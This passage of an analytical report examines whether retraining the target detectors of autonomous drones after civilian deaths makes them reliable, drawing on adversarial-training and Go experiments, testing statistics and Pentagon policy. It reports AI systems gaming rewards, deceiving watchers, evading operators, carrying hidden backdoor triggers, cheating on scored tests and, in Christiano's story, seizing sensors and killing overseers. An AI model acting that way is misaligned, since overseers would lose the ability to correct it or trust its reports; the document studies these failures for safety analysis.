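Version 6 does best on covered farm trucks, the failure that prompted the retraining, but it would flag almost twice as many civilian vehicles as the version that killed the farmer. Covered farm trucks are rare, so a small loss on all other vehicles outweighs a large gain on them, and developers who tested only those trucks would miss the loss and release version 6.

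Something similar happened during the development of ARMOR. After Wang and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with blacked-out backgrounds, its average score for cars with the most effective patch rose from 0.25 to 0.59. But it also began to report cars all over the background, and its average precision on unpatched pictures, which accounts for false detections, fell from 1.00 to 0.64. When they mixed the original pictures back in, average precision returned to 1.00 with no loss of resistance to the patch. They caught the problem because they measured false detections as well as the scores of real cars.

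Similar totals can also hide changes in which vehicles are wrongly flagged. Version 5 wrongly flagged 10 of the 1,000 other civilian vehicles and version 7 flags 9, a difference too small to show an improvement. The 9 may not be among the original 10. If version 7 has stopped flagging vans and started flagging ambulances, the army needs to know, so the developers should compare the versions picture by picture.

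Before release, engineers often convert a detector into a faster form with less precise numbers so that it can run on a small computer. This can move a score from one side of the threshold to the other, so the final tests should use the converted version on the drone's own hardware. The army also has to replace the old version on every drone in storage, because any drone that misses the update will still attack hay trucks.

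### What armies are known to do

The best-known military research on this subject comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, announced in 2019, paid researchers to develop defences and ways of testing them. The researchers released testing software and more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches. In 2025 DARPA started a follow-up programme, SABER, to build a team that attacks the US military's own AI systems and assesses how well they would work in battle.

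These programmes show that the Pentagon takes the problem seriously, but not that it has adversarially trained the detector in any particular weapon. Suitable training pictures may be scarce. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military object detectors, calls for large collections of images with physical patches in realistic military settings and notes that they are difficult and slow to make. The study deals with poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the training pictures. Retraining on battlefield recordings could let an enemy do this, for example by staging scenes for the drones to film. *AutoDetect* leaves open whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military detectors.

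Less is known about Russia. If the Ukrainian experts Beskrestnov and Kushnikov are right, its developers can collect data from V2U flights and simulate variations of them. If so, they probably retrain after failed attacks, which waste money. There is much less reason to think they retrain after a drone hits the wrong people, and no army has publicly described retraining a weapon's detector because it killed a civilian.

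## Why a retrained system can still fail

Suppose an army does retrain its detector after a drone kills a farmer, and the new version no longer mistakes his truck for a military one. A spokesman might reason like this:

1. The drone attacked because its detector misread hay under a tarpaulin.
2. The developers retrained the detector on that failure, and it now reads such trucks correctly.
3. The drone is therefore safe to use again.

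Engineers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by correcting the rule that caused it. In 1991 a timing error in the software of a US Patriot air-defence battery let a Scud missile through at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and 28 soldiers died. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that engineers can trace the rules in such a program and check what it will do. Once they correct the timing, it is correct for every missile. A detector has no such rule to correct, so after retraining it, developers have to test it to find out what else has changed.

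The spokesman's conclusion therefore depends on three assumptions he hasn't stated. The trucks in the new training pictures have to resemble the ones the drone will meet later. If an enemy is looking for other weaknesses, finding one has to be too difficult to be worthwhile. And the training must have taught the system what the developers wanted, rather than some other way to avoid the penalty. The most useful experiments on these assumptions come from outside warfare.

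### Retraining a filter for violent stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of whether retraining on failures could eliminate one kind of failure. In the test, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scores how likely the new sentence is to describe a character being injured, and the system discards any sentence that scores above a threshold. The injuries stand in for a catastrophe that must never happen. As on a drone, the system makes its decision by comparing a trained model's score with a threshold.

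The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages. Then they paid people to write passages describing injuries that it would miss. Another language model reworded the passages that fooled the classifier. In the last round, the writers also had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested substitutes. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier with the new passages, which human readers had labelled. The new passages totalled about 18,900.

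| Measure | Before training on attacks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Retraining made failures take about twice as long to find. The remaining failures were also milder on average. In one, a dead woman sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. But an attacker may need only one failure, and ten people with the tool could still find about 185 in an eight-hour day, compared with about 370 before retraining.

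The retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where nobody was trying to fool the classifier. The original classifier missed so few injuries that an improvement would have been hard to detect, but the researchers had hoped for one. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

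The system had few misses largely because it rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, a threshold so strict that it also rejected a quarter of the harmless ones. This does little harm, because the first model can write another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A drone with the same rule would attack a vehicle only if the software put the chance that it was civilian below 0.2%. That would probably spare many civilians without any retraining, provided the scores are reliable, but an army can't find another target as easily as the model can write another sentence.

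Even the strict threshold did not stop blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, so the sentence would have passed.

One likely reason is that the paid attackers had mostly written borderline injuries, which were the easiest to get past the classifier, so it was trained on few blatant ones of this kind. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the odd wording typical of these attacks, in which case the longer search times overstate how much it had learned about injuries. A drone's detector could fail in a similar way if developers photograph farm trucks in only one region with one camera. The detector may learn to associate that region's fields and light with "civilian". It would then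 do well on the test pictures, but the drone could still attack a hay truck elsewhere.

The experiment also found that attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. This is somewhat reassuring because it means retraining hadn't caused most of the final classifier's weaknesses, though it had failed to fix them.

Redwood's classifier was small, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to understand more of the stories but still have the same basic problem. Newer research on much larger models supports this. CNAS describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on a model that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. After standard safety training, the model behaved well on prompts like those in the safety training but still misbehaved on other tasks. In another experiment, Anthropic trained models to behave harmfully in response to a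 particular trigger. The models passed ordinary safety tests, and adversarial training did not remove the hidden behaviour. An enemy who poisons a detector's training pictures would be trying to plant this kind of trigger.

### New opponents for Go programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest freely available program, in 97% of games, even though amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It usually won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger. People can learn this trick and teach a beginner to defend against it.

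KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the adversary's success then fell steadily, until it lost all 50 games against one retrained version. The researchers could have stopped there and reported that the training had solved the problem, but they trained the adversary further against a retrained KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games. The new attack took more computing for each gain than the original one, so they thought that with much more training, beating KataGo might eventually take too much computing to be practical.

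In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether any of three straightforward defences would hold. The first was training on hand-made positions, which KataGo's developer was already doing. For the second, they trained an adversary against the latest version of the program, then trained the program against that adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's usual design was causing the weakness.

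The table shows how the defended programs did against new adversaries. A program's search is roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move, and more search makes it stronger. KataGo is already superhuman at a search of 64.

| Defence | New attack | Program's search | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Program gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
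| Hand-made positions, to December 2023 | Capturing a ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, to May 2024 | Capturing a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same outside adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different kind of network | Capturing a ring | 65,536 | 78% |

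None of the defences held, although some made attacks harder. The outside adversary won only 4% of games once the program searched 4,096 continuations, but the adversary from the last round won 42% even when the program searched 16 times as many. Anyone who had tested the program only against the outside adversary would have greatly overestimated its safety.

Known attacks were much easier to stop. After each round of training, the program usually beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, as long as it searched enough. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding a new one. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training defences. The defender therefore has to search for a long time to find many weaknesses, while the attacker needs to find only one. The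 adversary that made the program give away stones took 6% as much computing to train as the program it beat.

The program seems to have learned about particular rings instead of learning that rings can be captured. The new adversaries changed the size of the ring, its position or the small group of stones inside it. A human hardly notices these differences, but they made the program misjudge the danger again. Since the different network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training, in which these programs mostly play against copies of themselves that have the same weaknesses.

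Go seemed a favourable case because the rules are fixed, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the program's whole purpose is to be hard to beat. Image recognition has none of these advantages. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation behind the 2024 Go study, argued that no machine learning system with a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Results on images have improved since, but the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images.

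### The drone that attacked its own tower

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a thought experiment in which a drone turned on its operator. He spoke as if the Air Force had run it as a simulation, which caused what DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) calls a media frenzy. He then said he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

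Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* quotes the story at length. In it, a drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator has to approve each attack and sometimes refuses. The drone would score more without these refusals, so it kills the operator. When the trainers penalise it for this, it destroys the communications tower the operator uses to send refusals.

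Simple arithmetic shows why the penalty fails. Hamilton gave no point values, so suppose two missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator approves an attack on one and forbids an attack on the other.

| What the drone does | Points for every site | Same, with −100 for killing the operator | Points only for approved sites, with the same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 10 | 10 | 10 |
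| Kills the operator first, then destroys both sites | 20 | −80 | −100 |
| Destroys the tower first, then both sites | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The penalty deters the drone from killing the operator, but the drone can still score higher by disobeying in some other way than by obeying. If the trainers added a penalty for destroying the tower, the drone might fly out of radio range or attack before the operator could answer. The trainers would have to anticipate every such method. In the last column, they give points only for approved sites, so the drone no longer gains by silencing the operator. It could still gain by tricking the operator into approving a forbidden site, for instance by sending a misleading picture of it.

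A system can learn to appear successful without doing its task, as a robot arm did in a harmless experiment that CNAS describes. People trained the arm to grasp an object by watching it through a camera and rewarding it when it seemed to succeed. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. The training reinforced whatever movements the watchers approved, so the arm did not need to understand deception to learn this.

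Penalising the symptoms of bad behaviour can be worse than doing nothing, because it may remove a warning. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can check it for signs of cheating. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it but continue to cheat. CNAS therefore warns governments not to reject models merely because their reasoning mentions cheating during tests.

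### Systems that learn to prevent reports

In a 2021 story, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a larger version of the same problem. In it, people hand over investing, manufacturing and defence to AI systems whose work they no longer understand, so they judge the systems by results. At first the failures are easy to see. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages leaving it can be falsified to look reassuring.

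People sensibly penalise each failure they discover, and add cameras, satellites and auditors to catch the next one. This works for a long time, because the systems learn that any trouble they cause will probably be discovered. But they are still learning to avoid reports of trouble rather than trouble itself. Eventually they become capable enough to take over the sensors and replace the records with false, favourable ones, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

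Christiano wrote that he expected alignment to be somewhat easier than in this story and the outcome to be better. The story is useful because nobody in it does anything obviously foolish. Each correction makes sense on its own, but together they train the systems to produce clean records.

An army could make the same mistake with an ordinary detector, even though a detector cannot tamper with a report. Suppose the army acknowledges one in five wrongful strikes on buses and one in thirty on farm trucks, as in the earlier example, and has to choose between two versions of the software. Over the same number of launches, they would do the following:

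| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes on buses | 40 | 10 |
| Wrongful strikes on farm trucks | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |
| Strikes the army acknowledges | 10 | 7 |

An army that keeps the version with fewer acknowledged strikes will choose version B, which makes 60% more wrongful strikes. If it repeats this choice after every retraining, its detectors' mistakes may gradually shift to places where nobody reports them, without anyone intending it. The army can avoid this by choosing between versions using tests with known answers, or by sending people to count the strikes independently.

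### Evidence that retraining works

Retraining can still help. It stopped the original attack on KataGo and doubled the time people needed to fool Redwood's classifier, and ARMOR made car detectors much harder to fool with patches. The record for large language models is also better than the 2022 experiments might suggest. According to CNAS, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were unusually prone to exploiting loopholes in their tasks, but both companies later released more capable models that misbehaved less.

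The broadest recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. The study covered ten kinds of failure in language models, including deception, inventing facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. AI agents had up to 48 hours for each failure to invent ways of retraining a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents knew their scores on three to five tests of the failure but never saw the questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret from them.

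On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on the secret test. The gains held when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times the size. They also held in nearly all cases when another AI system tried to provoke the failure in the small models over several turns of questioning. These results are much stronger evidence than showing that a model now handles its training examples.

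The way Chen and colleagues kept score probably helped. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original result and a perfect one the retraining had closed:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, and set the total to zero if any test had not improved. For example, version 6 of the imagined detector in the previous section cut the errors on covered farm trucks from 30 to 2 in 100, closing 93% of the gap, but it got worse on other civilian vehicles, so its total is zero. Version 7 closed 90% of the gap on the farm trucks and 10% on the other vehicles. Its ordinary average would be 50%, but its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, which gives the developers a reason to work on the other vehicles next.

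When the agents worked on only one test of a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This suggests that the detector's developers should use more than one set of hay trucks. The sets could cover different regions, seasons and cargo, and the developers could keep one set back until the end.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours preparing the training examples. With about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored 65% in a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The unfinished version had already had some safety training, so the new examples don't account for the whole 65%.

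In comparison runs on the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, the full method closed between 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the problem remained. The agents could work only on failures for which somebody had already written a test. The researchers did not check whether the gains would last after a lot of further training on other tasks, and they looked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. They also warn that reducing one failure can worsen another.

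The researchers found that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded those attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Human developers under pressure to get a drone back into service could likewise repeat a test until the detector passed, so whoever runs the test should record every attempt.

Retraining can therefore reduce harm even if it does not make a drone safe. Version 7 would flag about 29% fewer civilian vehicles than version 5, which is a good reason to switch if the army will fly the drones anyway. But the army would lose this gain if commanders believed the fault was gone and launched over 40% more drones.

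### What carries over to a small detector

When the detector on a drone like the V2U does well in tests and badly in combat, the cause is a simple one, such as dust on the lens or a kind of truck that the developers never photographed. The detector only scores one picture after another, so it has no goal that an operator could obstruct, no plan to conceal anything, and no way to distinguish a test from combat. Some language models apparently can recognize tests. CNAS reports that in certain tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for the previous model, and that it misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed this awareness.

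Penalizing errors on civilian vehicles more heavily can make a detector flag fewer of them without teaching it to tell them from military ones. Suppose the training set contains 50 army trucks and 50 farm trucks that look identical to the detector. With the usual loss, it does best by giving every truck a "military" score of 0.5. If the developers count errors on civilian vehicles ten times as heavily, the best score falls to 50/(50 + 10 × 50), or about 0.09. The detector then stops flagging the farm trucks, but it also misses the army trucks. This protects civilians only as long as the army accepts the missed targets. If someone lowers the confidence threshold to detect the army trucks again, the farm trucks also become targets again.

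Redwood's results apply fairly directly to detectors, since developers in both cases correct the examples they have and hope the model handles the rest. Detector developers may have the harder task. Redwood's attackers could write a description of a new injury in under an hour, while a developer who wants to know how a detector handles loaded farm trucks in snow has to find the trucks and wait for snow. Simulated pictures are quicker to make, but they add another difference between training and use.

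The Go results matter most where an enemy is trying to fool the drone. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries could not see the program's weights, but they could query its network without limit. An army that recovers an unexploded drone may be in a better position, especially if the software is unencrypted, as Ukrainian researchers say it was on a module they examined. Its engineers can run the detector on thousands of pictures and look for paint patterns that hide a truck from it. The side that launched the drone may learn of the weakness only when its drones start to miss. It can then retrain them, but the enemy will also get the improved version the next time a drone fails to explode.

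Farmers and bus drivers don't search for a drone's weaknesses, so the high win rates in Go would be a poor estimate of how often a retrained drone hits civilians by mistake. An enemy that does search for weaknesses endangers civilians more indirectly, for instance by learning to build more convincing decoys.

The thought experiments would become more relevant if armies used software that plans. In its AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by CNAS, the US Department of Defense accepts "imperfect alignment" as a lesser risk than moving too slowly. A program that assigns targets to a swarm and earns points for each one destroyed could score higher by launching just before the radio link is due to fail, so that no operator can call off the attack. It could learn to do this without resenting operators or even having a concept of them, given enough practice runs in which attacks cancelled by operators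 earned no points.

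## What would show that a drone is under reliable control

An army has reliable control of a drone if it has good reason before launch to be confident that the drone will stay within set limits and that someone can stop it. A drone may have hit only army trucks so far by luck, so that record alone does not show reliable control.

High average accuracy is not enough to show that a drone is under reliable control, because its detector can still fail every time in a rare situation. For example, if 1 in 1,000 vehicles is a bus with luggage on its roof, a detector that mistakes every such bus for a target but classifies all other vehicles correctly is still 99.9% accurate.

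A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. CNAS describes a program trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin had always been at the far right, and when the researchers moved it, the program ignored it and ran to the right. It had passed every earlier test because running right had always led it to the coin.

A human watching the system does not guarantee control. In 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries had crews, but a Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

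### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a drone makes a wrongful attack with probability *p* on each launch, and one launch doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* test launches all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run without errors would be very surprising, so statisticians usually rule out any *p* that would give such a run less than a 5% chance. The largest *p* they can't rule out satisfies

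(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, means that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrongful attacks in 100,000 at that rate |
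|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

Even at Russia's reported launch rate for the Molniya-2 in September 2025, 30,000 launches would take more than a year. After that testing, the army could still expect up to about ten wrongful attacks per 100,000 launches. Somebody has to decide before the test whether that rate is acceptable, because statistics can't settle it.

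A reliable drone can also fail this test. If a drone's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. Developers could plan from the start to allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,000 trials to show the same limit. They may be tempted to adjust the software and repeat the test instead. If they test ten versions that all fail exactly 1 time in 10,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 30,000 trials without a failure.

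It also matters whether the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each launch or to each civilian vehicle the drone passes. If it applies to each vehicle and a drone passes 150 of them per launch, its risk of attacking one is about 1.5% per launch. In 100,000 launches, that would mean about 1,500 wrongful attacks instead of ten.

### Trials that resemble the war

The rule of three works only if the trials are a random sample of the situations the drone will meet. Suppose developers run all 30,000 trials in clear weather, but 5% of the army's launches take place in snow, where the drone wrongly attacks 2% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times the limit the developers thought they had shown. Running more trials in clear weather would not reveal the errors in snow.

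The developers could test each kind of situation separately. Four seasons, three kinds of landscape and two kinds of light make 24 combinations, so 30,000 trials of each would total 720,000. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

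An enemy makes the problem worse by reacting to the drone. If enemy soldiers notice that it spares farm trucks, they may start to carry ammunition in them. The army will then want to retrain the detector so that the drone attacks farm trucks, and the old trials will no longer apply because both the traffic and the software will have changed. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, but the Go experiments showed that a program can beat the opponents it trained against and still lose to a new one.

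### What remains of the evidence after retraining

Retraining changes the detector's weights, so the 30,000 trials tested a version that the army no longer uses. If the developers test the new version on only 300 launches, those trials alone can show only that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

An army can reuse some of the evidence about the old version by comparing that version with the new one. The new version can misidentify a vehicle only if the old one also misidentified it or the two disagree about it. The new error rate is therefore at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement doesn't require anyone to label the pictures, so the army can run both versions on video of hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

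Suppose the versions disagree on 40 of 300,000 vehicles. People need to examine only those 40. If two of them are civilian vehicles that the new version wrongly flagged, retraining has added errors on about 1 vehicle in 150,000, or at most about 1 in 48,000 with 95% confidence. This adds little to the old limit of 1 in 10,000.

The method has two weaknesses. The video has to come from places like those where the drone will fly, and an army that retrained its detector because it had never filmed hay trucks may still have little footage of them. The comparison also tests only the detector, but a detector that recognises a tank sooner may make the drone dive from a different angle. Only new flights can show whether the drone still misses the building next door.

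### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For some detectors, mathematicians can prove that no small change to a picture will alter the result. One is the simple detector described earlier, which reports an army truck if the score is above zero. Its weights add up to 100, and a farm truck scores −0.4. Changing every pixel by less than 0.4/100 = 0.004 can't raise the score to zero, so within that limit no attacker can make the detector report this truck as an army truck. If the weights added up to 30, the limit would be about 0.013, or three steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

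Another method, randomised smoothing, also works for complicated classifiers. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture and reports the label that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and at least 99% of noisy copies would get the same label, no change smaller than about 0.58 can alter the result. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, so the size of the change is √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore covers faint changes spread over the whole picture, but not a complete change to one pixel or a painted roof, which would change many pixels.

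These guarantees are more certain than a test because they cover every change within the limit, including those made by attacks nobody has invented yet. But each guarantee applies to one picture and shows only that the detector's answer will stay the same. If the detector already mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, the proof may show that it will keep making that mistake. A guarantee also can't cover a kind of truck missing from the training pictures, a family standing nearby or a drone that hits a wall.

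### Limits that do not rely on the detector

An army can limit what a drone does even when its detector is wrong. Some of these limits are rules written in ordinary software, which engineers can check directly. Retraining the detector does not change that code, so most of the evidence that the code works remains valid.

| Limit | Holds if the detector is wrong | Holds without a radio |
|---|---|---|
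| Fixed search area and time | Yes | Yes |
| List of forbidden places | Yes | Yes |
| Excluded target classes | No | Yes |
| No attacks on people | Partly | Yes |
| Human approval | If the person notices the error | No |
| Abort command | If the person notices in time | No |

A smaller search area and a shorter search reduce the number of civilians the drone encounters. Cutting the area from 25 to 5 square kilometres and the time from 60 to 20 minutes reduces the product of area and time to one fifteenth. The area limit fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong. If the estimate may be off by 300 metres in any direction, only the middle 400 metres of a permitted strip one kilometre wide are safe. The limit also fails if a bus drives into the area after launch.

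A list of forbidden places, such as hospitals and schools, has the same navigation problem and also depends on an accurate map. The school in Minab was listed in a database as a military site. Excluding a class of object, such as ambulances, is even weaker, because it fails if the detector mistakes an ambulance for an army truck.

Under a ban on attacking people, a drone won't chase a farmer across a field unless its software mistakes the farmer for a permitted object. But an attack on a truck can still kill the driver. The ban also doesn't protect bystanders unless the drone checks for them and aborts its attack when it detects them.

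Human approval can catch errors that programmers did not foresee, if the person has enough time and a good picture. If 20 drones each propose a target to one operator every 30 seconds, the operator has 1.5 seconds for each proposal. In the earlier example of a town, the detector flagged 95 military and 199 civilian vehicles. An unhurried reviewer who rejects 95% of the civilian vehicles would approve about 10 of them, while a hurried reviewer who rejects 30% would approve about 139. If both approve every military vehicle, civilian vehicles make up about 10% of the first reviewer's approvals and 59% of the second's.

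People also tend to trust a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Armies add to the time pressure by choosing faster systems. In 2025, British forces in Estonia tested a prototype called Project ASGARD, which was presented as a way to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates its own time pressure can't use it to excuse skipping precautions. This seems right, although saving time on routine work could also leave more time for checking.

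An abort command needs a radio link and enough time. A drone diving from 300 metres at 40 metres per second hits the ground in 7.5 seconds. If the operator takes three seconds to spot a child and one to send the command, and the drone takes two to pull up, 1.5 seconds remain. Jamming can block the command altogether. Programmers could make the drone attack only while it receives a permission signal, but the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming that signal. Armies wanted autonomy so that jamming couldn't stop their attacks. The V2Us recovered in late 2025 had no radio link, so they could receive neither an abort command nor a permission signal.

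Armies can combine several limits, but the benefit is easy to overstate. If the detector makes an error on 1 vehicle in 1,000 and the operator misses one error in ten, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the operator catches errors just as often when their cause also confuses people. Fog, or a farm truck painted green, may mislead both. The abort needs its own tests too, and by the rule of three, 30 successful aborts with no failures show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than one time in ten.

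### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners often call for *meaningful human control*, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, *tracking*, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Their second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

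Developers can partly test tracking by changing one thing in a scene at a time, such as the colour of a tarpaulin or whether thirty people are standing at a bus stop. Of these, only the people should affect whether the drone attacks. A detector that reacts to the tarpaulin and ignores the people fails the tracking condition, even if its average accuracy is high. Checking tracing requires interviews and records. The army must be able to name someone who knew the drone's error rate, understood the area and approved the launch.

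On this account, a human in the loop does not guarantee control. An operator who approves a target every 1.5 seconds can hardly respond to the facts, and one who has never seen the test results doesn't understand the system. Conversely, a drone without a radio might meet both conditions in a stretch of open sea where the only vessels are warships.

The Zaporizhzhia strike shows why both conditions are needed. If the Ukrainian account is correct, tracing is easy because the operators chose a gas station and could foresee the danger. But nothing in the drone's known design would have made it respond to people at the pumps. The operators may have had control in the everyday sense of getting the kind of attack they wanted, but the drone did not respond to the moral reasons against attacking.

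The definition's main weakness is that it sets no threshold. No detector can respond to every relevant reason, and the military advantage of destroying a truck may change within an hour. Tracking is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding when a drone has passed.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks.

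A drone sent to find any propane tank would count as autonomous under these rules, because its operator chose a general class of objects rather than a specific group of targets. In practice, people disagree about what "autonomous" means, and Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions for that reason in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the intended area and time. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS, notes that the previous version of the directive said "ensure", which is stricter. The new wording better reflects what tests can show, but the directive doesn't specify how many trials are needed or set a maximum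 error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

The directive requires any change to the system after the first operational tests, which would include retraining its detector, to go through suitable checks. These must confirm that critical safety features have not got worse, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. But the Pentagon's testing director decides much of what the checks involve, and a new senior review is needed only if the weapon differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Adding pictures of hay trucks to the training data would probably not trigger that review, although moving the drone from a desert to a city might.

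Before approving a weapon for use, the officials must also verify that its makers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because a known fault should not stay in use, but fast correction leaves less time to test the new version. An army would have to run about 4,300 new trials a day to complete 30,000 and return a drone to service within a week.

The public has little evidence of how the review process works. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the older directive. An official asked about this in 2023 said he couldn't comment on individual systems. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

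The rules may soon change, as a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In April it had quietly revised its targeting doctrine, which now refers to future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

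Other recent orders favour speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September 28 memo on counter-drone weapons bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk", in the words of ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. The memo does not cover attack drones, but a similar rule would be hard to apply to trained software, because nobody can tell whether retraining has created a new risk without testing for it. Two days after the memo, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a plan for a separate military command for autonomous warfare, which also emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

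### Anthropic and the Pentagon

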